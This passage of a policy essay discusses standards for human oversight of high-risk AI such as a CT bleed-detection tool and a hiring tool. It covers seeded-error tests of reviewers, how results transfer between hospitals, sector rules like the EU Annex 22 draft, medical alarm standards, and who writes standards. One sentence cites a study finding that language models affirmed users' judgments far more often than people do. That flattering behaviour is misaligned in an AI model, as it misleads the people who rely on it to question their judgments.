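- the later diagnosis or other outcome, with its source and date;
- a separate, restricted list of the seeded cases.

Many systems require a reason only when someone overrides an output. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends also documenting reasons for agreement and auditing a sample of agreements. An organisation that reviews only overrides can find unnecessary overrides but not errors that its overseers accepted. Random samples often miss rare errors, so the organisation also needs to test overseers with seeded errors.

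Detailed logs also let managers watch individual employees. If a radiologist fears that each override will count against her, she may accept model results she doubts, which makes oversight worse. Access to individual employees' records should therefore be limited to training and serious safety concerns, with department-level figures used for everything else.

### Using model evaluations at a new site

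Tests of the model alone remain essential because the other parts of an oversight standard depend on the results. The interface should show the error rates for each kind of flag. Known weaknesses, such as errors on blurred scans or poor audio, become warnings and escalation triggers. The frequency and severity of errors help determine the risk tier. In the rule for when a review is worthwhile, the model test provides p, the chance that an output is wrong, and the seeded test provides r, the share of errors that reviewers correct. The model test also provides real failures to use as seeds.

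Some of these results change at a new site even if the tool works as before. In the sample hospital, where 50 of 1,000 patients had a bleed, two in three red flags were correct. Suppose the tool still gives a red flag to 80% of patients with a bleed and 2.1% of the others at a hospital where only 10 in 1,000 patients have a bleed. It would give red flags to 8 patients with a bleed and about 21 without one, so only about 28% of red flags would be correct. The second hospital would fail the sample specification, which required at least half of red flags to be correct. If it showed its radiologists the first hospital's figures, it would also mislead them.

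The detection and false-alarm rates may also change, because the new hospital has different scanners and patients. Gaube and colleagues also note that a model's performance can degrade over time. A list of known weaknesses transfers better, since movement is likely to spoil a scan anywhere, but a new site may add weaknesses of its own. Results for overseers transfer worst because they depend on the staff, the workload and the local fallback. A provider's test with rested specialists therefore can't establish how a junior doctor will perform at night.

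A hospital adopting the tool could first run it on the hospital's own past scans and recalculate the figures shown on the screen. It could then hold a trial period in which radiologists report every scan before seeing the tool's output, and run a seeded test once the tool is in normal use. After a major update, it should repeat the steps that the update affects. The seeded scans may also need replacing, because a better model will no longer make the obvious errors and radiologists will mainly face subtle ones.

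## Whether the standards should be common

Every hospital that adopts the CT tool has to test its own oversight, because results from another site may not carry over. It doesn't follow that every hospital should also invent its own screens, logs and escalation rules. The argument for common standards has five premises:

1. Separate designs cause errors, or prevent people from comparing and auditing oversight.
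2. High-stakes uses share features that a standard can specify.
3. Researchers know enough to specify those features well.
4. Standards bodies can write the specification legitimately and in time.
5. Conforming to a standard changes how people oversee a system, as well as what their employer documents.

The argument depends on all five premises, but a premise can hold for one part of a standard and fail for another. For example, researchers may know enough to specify a log but not enough to specify when a screen should show an explanation.

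### Separate designs, errors and comparison

The closest evidence that uncoordinated designs cause errors comes from hospital alarms. Staff miss some alarms and mistake others for different sounds, according to surveys cited in *Evaluation of the Characteristics and Machine Learning-Based Identification Accuracy*. In a 2017 survey, the alarm had gone off in about 40% of the incidents and near-misses caused by alarm problems. *Re-Sounding Alarms* argues that, because many manufacturers supply hospitals, common signals make communication between machines and staff more consistent. But the survey does not show that differences between manufacturers caused these incidents. Staff also miss alarms because the ward is noisy or there are too many alarms.

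AI tools could cause similar confusion. A radiologist who works at two hospitals might learn at one that a yellow flag means a possible bleed and at the other that it means an unreadable image. Experiments on AI advice usually give each participant a single tool, so they do not show how often such mix-ups happen.

Variety also has benefits, because designers learn what works by trying different things. A standard based on the first version of Penda's tool in Nairobi, for example, would have required clinical officers to click for advice, a design that Penda later abandoned. A common design can also spread a fault, so that every hospital using it overlooks the same kind of bleed.

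This is a good objection to common screens, but it is weak against common measures. Suppose two hospitals each test their radiologists with 60 seeded bleeds. Hospital A counts any report that mentions the bleed, even if the mention was added in a correction the next day, and records 57 catches, or 95%. Hospital B counts only reports that mention the bleed and are finished within an hour, and records 48, or 80%. By A's definition, B would have recorded 58. B's radiologists did better, but its published figure is lower, and neither a patient nor an inspector could tell. Shared definitions would also make variety more useful, since hospital A can't learn from B's screen until it knows that B's results are better.

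### Shared features and sector rules

The overseers of the CT tool and the hiring tool both need to see what data the tool used, reject its output easily and pass doubtful cases to someone who will respond. The hospital and the employer both need a log, a fallback and a way to test whether people catch errors. A standard can specify these things without mentioning medicine or recruitment.

Specific requirements carry over less well from one setting to another. A ten-minute limit for answering an escalated case makes sense for a suspected bleed but not for a job application. A duty to compare every output with the later outcome suits head scans but not rejected job applications. Without such details, a common standard might be so general that almost any organisation could claim to meet it. Critics could reasonably prefer to leave oversight standards to regulators who know their own field.

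Medicine manufacturing shows what those regulators can do. From July to October 2025, the European Commission and PIC/S, a cooperation scheme for medicines inspectorates, consulted on Annex 22, which would add a section on AI to the EU's rules for good manufacturing practice. The European Medicines Agency reported about 1,300 comments and expected a final text by the end of 2026. *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, a November 2026 article in Pharmaceutical Online by the compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari, describes the consultation draft.

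The draft covers AI in critical applications, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It accepts only models that stay fixed in use and always give the same output for the same input. Under the draft, companies should not use generative AI or large language models in these applications. That rule would exclude tools such as Penda's, so a common standard could hardly adopt it.

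The draft lets a company test a model less if a person makes the decision with the model's input, but the company must then document that person's responsibility and monitor their training and consistency "like any other manual process". The person may have to review every output, depending on how critical the task is and how much the model has been tested. Under a rule called "No decrease", the model's acceptance criteria must be at least as high as the performance of the process it replaces, so the company has to measure how well its staff do the job before it can approve the model. The draft also suggests that a model could mark low-confidence results as "undecided".

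These provisions are much more specific than Article 14 of the AI Act. They suit an industry that already monitors manual work and has specialist inspectors. Allowing less testing in exchange for human review would be risky elsewhere, since people in experiments often failed to correct biased or wrong advice. If a hiring manager's review allowed the provider to test its tool less, applicants could lose one protection without gaining another. Monitoring the manager would help only if it measured how she responds to wrong scores, because a manager who accepts every score would still pass a check for consistency.

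But the best lesson in Bhandari's article applies beyond medicines. A drug company he advised used AI to classify the risk of deviations, meaning departures from approved procedures. Staff approved each classification, and each looked reasonable. When the company compared several months of results by site, it found that one packaging site never received a "high" rating, although some of its deviations deserved one. The model was trained on data from a site that made sterile products, and it rated events low or medium when words such as "sterile" were missing. The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site whose data it was not trained on.

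This is one consultant's account of one client, but the fault closely resembles the hiring tool's errors with second-language speakers. Both show up only when someone compares groups. A common standard could require that comparison in every field, so that employers would not have to discover the problem themselves. It could also define shared terms such as "human-in-the-loop", which already has several meanings. Annex 22 adds another by using it for qualified people who check generative AI in *non-critical* work.

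European law gives a further reason to keep sector rules. The European Commission assesses harmonised standards against a checklist, which states that requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. A rule that a radiologist must have two minutes for each flagged scan concerns the hospital's resources, so it would probably fail this check. A harmonised standard could require the provider to state how much time a review takes, but health authorities would have to make sure hospitals allow that time.

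### The alarm sounds in IEC 60601-1-8

The history of medical alarm sounds shows the risk of standardising an interface early. In 2006, IEC 60601-1-8, the international standard for alarms on medical equipment, specified a set of melodies for problems such as low oxygen or a failing heart. The sensible aim was to let a nurse hear from across the ward what kind of problem a patient had, whichever company had made the monitor.

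The melodies were very hard to learn. All eight had the same rhythm (three notes, then two), the same range and, in practice, the same tone quality, so only the tune distinguished them. Better speakers later made more natural sounds possible, but *Improved pointer in auditory alarms enhances response accuracy* notes that the melodies were unnecessarily uniform even for the technology of the time. One of the melodies' original developers joined the calls to replace them. A better set had existed since 1986, but the people responsible had rejected it after inviting interested parties to listen over a telephone line and give their opinions. In 2015, Atyeo and Sanderson showed that sounds similar to the rejected set outperformed the ones in the standard.

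A 2012 update to the standard kept the melodies. Researchers then designed replacements and tested them before adoption. *The learnability and localizability of auditory alarms*, by McDougall, Edworthy and colleagues, describes four new sets designed to be easier to recognise and to locate in a room. The standard changed in 2020, 14 years after it introduced the melodies. It now recommends *auditory icons*, sounds that resemble the problem, such as breathing for ventilation and bubbling for oxygen.

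Edworthy, Talbot and Martin (2025), in *Responding to clinical alarms in unfolding simulated clinical scenarios*, compared three of the icons with three variants of the old general alarm. The 83 volunteers had to identify alarms while watching a stream of letters for repeats. In each scenario of 12 alarms, those who heard icons correctly identified about 10.7 on average and responded in about 2.9 seconds, compared with about 9.6 and 3.6 seconds for those who heard the older kind. The volunteers had an average age of 20 and took part online, so the test does not show how much nurses would gain on a ward. Edworthy also led the project that produced the new sounds, but earlier studies also found an advantage for icons. The three researchers expect the gap to widen when people have to tell more than three alarms apart.

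Manufacturers have been slow to adopt the icons. Edworthy and colleagues explain that the melodies became common partly because the earlier standard recommended nothing else, and that users now expect alarms to sound like that. The earlier standard therefore helped create expectations that make the icons harder to introduce.

A standards committee in 2020 might well have required every AI tool to explain its advice, since explanations seemed an obvious safeguard. A year later, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept advice whether it was right or wrong. A sceptic could conclude that committees should wait for the evidence before setting standards.

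Waiting has drawbacks too, because without a standard each manufacturer chooses its own sounds, and these may be no better. The committee was wrong to prescribe sounds that nobody had shown to work. The present version handles uncertainty better. Its specified sounds are the default, but a manufacturer can use others and still claim compliance if they perform better on measures set out in the standard. IEC (2020) also added an annex with non-binding guidance on how to validate auditory icons.

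The same arrangement could work for parts of the oversight interface. A standard could describe a default screen that has passed tests with real overseers, and accept any other screen that does at least as well. This requires an agreed test, which is harder to write for oversight than for alarms. Testing the oxygen alarm means checking whether listeners recognise it, but a test of radiologists needs realistic errors, enough scans and a count of needless overrides. If no default has passed such a test, the committee does not yet know enough to prescribe one.

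Other features can be justified from what is already known, without an experiment. These include showing the date of a scan, recording what appeared on the screen and making sure that the "reject" button works.

### Who writes the standards

Even a well-informed committee may lack the authority to decide how much risk other people should bear. Setting the limit on missed bleeds and the alarm threshold for differences between groups of applicants involves moral choices as well as technical ones. In September 2025 the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* observed that CEN and CENELEC, both private bodies, would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about safety and fundamental rights.

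The letter opened an inquiry into a complaint by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors corporate lobbying. The group objected that the joint AI committee does not publish its minutes or its members' affiliations, and claimed that large technology companies dominate the committee. The group wanted the committee to follow rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, with public affiliations, balanced membership and consultants who name their clients.

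The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) that EU law should not rely on standards to define ethical values or fundamental rights. KAN (2025), a German commission on occupational safety and standards, wants people affected by a standard to be able to take part free of charge. It also supports a guaranteed minimum level of participation and stronger voting rights for groups that represent society.

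The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) replies that transparency is part of a code of conduct that all participants must follow. The Commission later told the Ombudsman that drafting needs industry's technical knowledge and that the expert-group rules on conflicts of interest would exclude companies that provide AI. Seven Commission officials are registered with the committee as observers, and about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with the level of technical detail and with how the standards fitted together.

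The reply also cites a survey in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. This is some evidence against the charge of industry dominance, but outsiders can't check the figure because the full results are on a platform that requires a login. The "independents" may include consultants with industry clients. A head count is also a weak measure of influence, since a company can pay an engineer to attend every meeting and a small charity may manage only some of them.

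Civil society has a real presence on the committee. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), for which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) provides the secretariat, reports that around 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the committee's November 2025 meeting, including representatives of consumers, trade unions, small businesses and equality bodies. A small-business representative leads the working group on quality and risk management, and ETUC leads the group on inclusiveness. EU grants average €1.37 million a year for the consumer organisation ANEC and €366,000 for ETUC, but these sums cover work on standards of every kind. The Commission acknowledges that such groups still struggle with the cost and length of the process.

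The European Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). The Ombudsman concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But the Ombudsman also encouraged the Commission to press the bodies for more transparency and made a series of suggestions, which gave the complainant some support for its central demand.

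Public access to the standards is a separate dispute, because standards bodies sell their documents. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The Commission accepts that it must disclose a standard once it has cited it in the Official Journal. It argues that this duty does not cover drafts, minutes and agendas, because they have no legal effect and releasing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* noted in April 2026 that the Court had not decided whether the public interest extends to drafting documents.

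If the Commission is correct, a rejected applicant has a right to read the hiring tool's oversight standard only after the committee has made its choices. CEN and CENELEC point to the public enquiry, in which anyone in a member country can comment on the draft through the national standards body. But people can comment usefully only if they know the draft exists, can get it and can understand it. The applicant would also have no minutes showing why the committee chose one threshold over another.

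Openness can conflict with speed. The Commission told the November 2025 meeting that the delays were largely due to a shortage of technical expertise. The emergency measures of October 2025, which set up a small drafting group and allow a vote to be skipped, save time by giving people fewer chances to object. CEN-CENELEC replies that it consulted the subsidised consumer, labour, environmental and small-business groups on the decision, and that the working groups still see each draft before the enquiry. Most high-risk duties have been postponed until December 2027 or later, so the oversight standard could still arrive in time, though providers might have only a few months to adapt.

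The Commission could write *common specifications* itself, which the AI Act allows if standards are missing or inadequate. This would give the choices to a public authority, although not necessarily one with more expertise in radiology or hiring. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to write them but would reconsider if the finished standards failed its review. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) describes a wider reform proposed by the Commission, with new requirements on transparency, inclusiveness and access to standards. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on it.

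The legitimacy objection is strongest where a standard decides how much harm is acceptable. The format of a log affects applicants only indirectly, and few of them would want a say in it. They care much more about whether an employer may ignore a selection-rate ratio of 0.81. A standards body could therefore define how to calculate the ratio and leave the threshold to legislators, or to a regulator who must publish reasons and answer to the people affected.

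### Practice and paperwork

A legitimate standard may still produce only the kind of paperwork that satisfies a checklist, without anyone catching more bleeds.

Medical alarms show that conforming to a standard can change practice as well as documents, and that the change can be for the worse. *Re-Sounding Alarms* describes the melodies in IEC 60601-1-8 as widely adopted and routinely heard in hospitals across the world. Compliance was voluntary, but manufacturers built the sounds into their devices, so nurses heard them whether or not anyone at their hospital had read the standard. A requirement for the CT tool to display the scan date would probably work the same way. Requirements on radiologists' behaviour are less reliable, because manufacturers cannot design a product that guarantees a radiologist will be careful.

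Some financial regulators doubt that oversight should focus on the person reviewing outputs. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, put more weight on retaining overall accountability. There is a good argument for this. A loan officer who approves hundreds of recommendations a day can't fix the model, hire more staff or withdraw the product, whereas a senior manager can, and has a reason to if she must answer for the results. Naming the loan officer as the safeguard may also make it easier for senior managers to blame the officer when something goes wrong.

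But accountability usually takes effect after the harm. It may lead a hospital's managers to improve the CT tool next year, but it doesn't correct tonight's report. It also depends on someone noticing the harm, which is much more likely after a death than after thousands of applicants have each lost a few points. And a manager can answer for oversight only if there are records of how well it works, which common measures would supply. The regulators' view is therefore more a reason to extend standards beyond the individual reviewer, to the people who set staffing levels and can suspend a system, than a reason to do without them.

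Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, makes a different criticism. Article 14 treats oversight mainly as a matter between one person and one system, whereas Banks argues that the quality of oversight depends on relations between people. On this view, a radiologist develops and uses her expertise by working with others, rather than carrying it as a stock of knowledge from one hospital to the next. Banks draws on research by Pakarinen and Huising, who found this pattern in fields including radiology, policing, financial trading and law.

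Relations among professionals matter because colleagues question each other's judgments. A tool that appears certain may make a radiologist less inclined to ask for a second opinion and, over time, less tolerant of criticism. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgments 49% more often than people did, though this is only indirect evidence about the radiologist's tool, which marks bleeds and does not chat. Relations with developers matter because the radiologist knows how the department works and the developer knows how the model fails. Banks also includes relations with the people affected. A job applicant, for example, may know that her microphone failed, which the manager and the developer cannot tell from her score.

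Several earlier findings fit this account. Fear of supervisors discouraged overrides in the Polish job centres, and coaching may have helped Penda's clinicians respond to alerts. The veterinary radiologists who recorded a first reading consulted colleagues less often, so a screen can also affect whether people talk to each other.

A standard cannot make colleagues trust each other, but it can require a channel through which radiologists report faults to the provider, time to discuss disputed scans and a way for applicants to challenge a score. An organisation could satisfy each requirement with a meeting that nobody takes seriously. Auditors should therefore check the results, such as how many reported faults the provider repaired and how many challenges changed a decision. Banks does not deny that the design features in Article 14 can help. The relational account is more a reason to add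 requirements to a common standard than a reason to reject one.

### Four options compared

The premises hold to different degrees for different matters, so the choice is wider than between a common standard and none. Four options are worth comparing:

- **One detailed standard** would prescribe screens, patterns, time limits and thresholds for every field.
- **A common core with sector annexes** would fix terms, logs, basic controls and test methods for everyone, and leave time limits and pass marks to each field.
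- **Performance requirements only** would set results, such as a minimum detection rate, and leave all designs open.
- **A shared reporting template** would oblige organisations to describe their oversight in the same format, without requiring any particular arrangement or result.

The table rates them on criteria taken from the five premises. The ratings are judgments and assume a competent committee does the work.

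| Criterion | One detailed standard | Core with annexes | Performance only | Template only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison and audit | Easy | Easy within a sector, partial between sectors | Easy if everyone uses the same tests | Easy for arrangements, hard for results |
| Fit with different uses | Poor | Good | Good if pass marks vary by use | Good |
| Damage if the evidence proves wrong | Large, since everyone copies the mistake | Smaller, if the core stays basic | Small for designs, large if tests are unrealistic | Small |
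| Moral choices left to standards bodies | Many | Few, if public authorities set the pass marks | Few on the same condition | Very few |
| Time needed | Long | Core fairly short, annexes longer | Long, since tests need developing | Short |
| Effect on practice | Strong on products, uncertain on people | Strong on products, stronger on people if annexes require tests | Strong if tests are realistic | Weak |

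A single detailed standard has no obvious advocate, but parts of the European system push drafters towards one. The Commission's checklist for harmonised standards calls for wording clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and the easiest way to achieve this is to prescribe more. The alarm melodies were specified clearly enough to meet that requirement.

The core with annexes has the best precedent. For the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, the European Commission requested horizontal standards with a "generic framework, methodology and taxonomy" that others can use to develop product-specific ones. The medical-equipment series that includes the alarm standard has a similar structure, with general requirements and separate parts for particular devices. Annex 22 could become a sector annex, although it was written to fit the rules on medicines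 rather than a common core on oversight.

Green's demand for evidence before anyone relies on oversight supports performance requirements, as do the empirical tests described by Langer and colleagues. But performance requirements alone favour large organisations. At the sample hospital's error rate, a clinic that scans 1,000 heads a year would need 20 years to collect 60 of the tool's real misses for a seeded test. It would have to borrow cases or adopt a design that someone else had tested. A core standard with a proven default would give the clinic such a design, and a large hospital could still try something better under the performance requirements.

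The template by Gaube and colleagues comes closest to the reporting option. It would reveal that an employer has nobody who compares scores between groups, but the employer could report this and change nothing. Publication might embarrass the employer into acting, and regulators would learn which arrangements exist before deciding what to require. BEUC's objection to standards that define fundamental rights only partly supports this option, because BEUC wants legislation, not each organisation, to settle such questions.

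The core with annexes does best overall on these criteria, but its advantage depends on somebody writing the annexes. Hiring has no inspectorate comparable to the one for medicines, and employers in different industries may have little interest in agreeing on an annex. Without one, applicants would have only the core, which requires logs and working controls but sets no threshold for action. A reporting template could fill part of that gap at first, since a future committee could then base the threshold on employers' figures rather than opinion.
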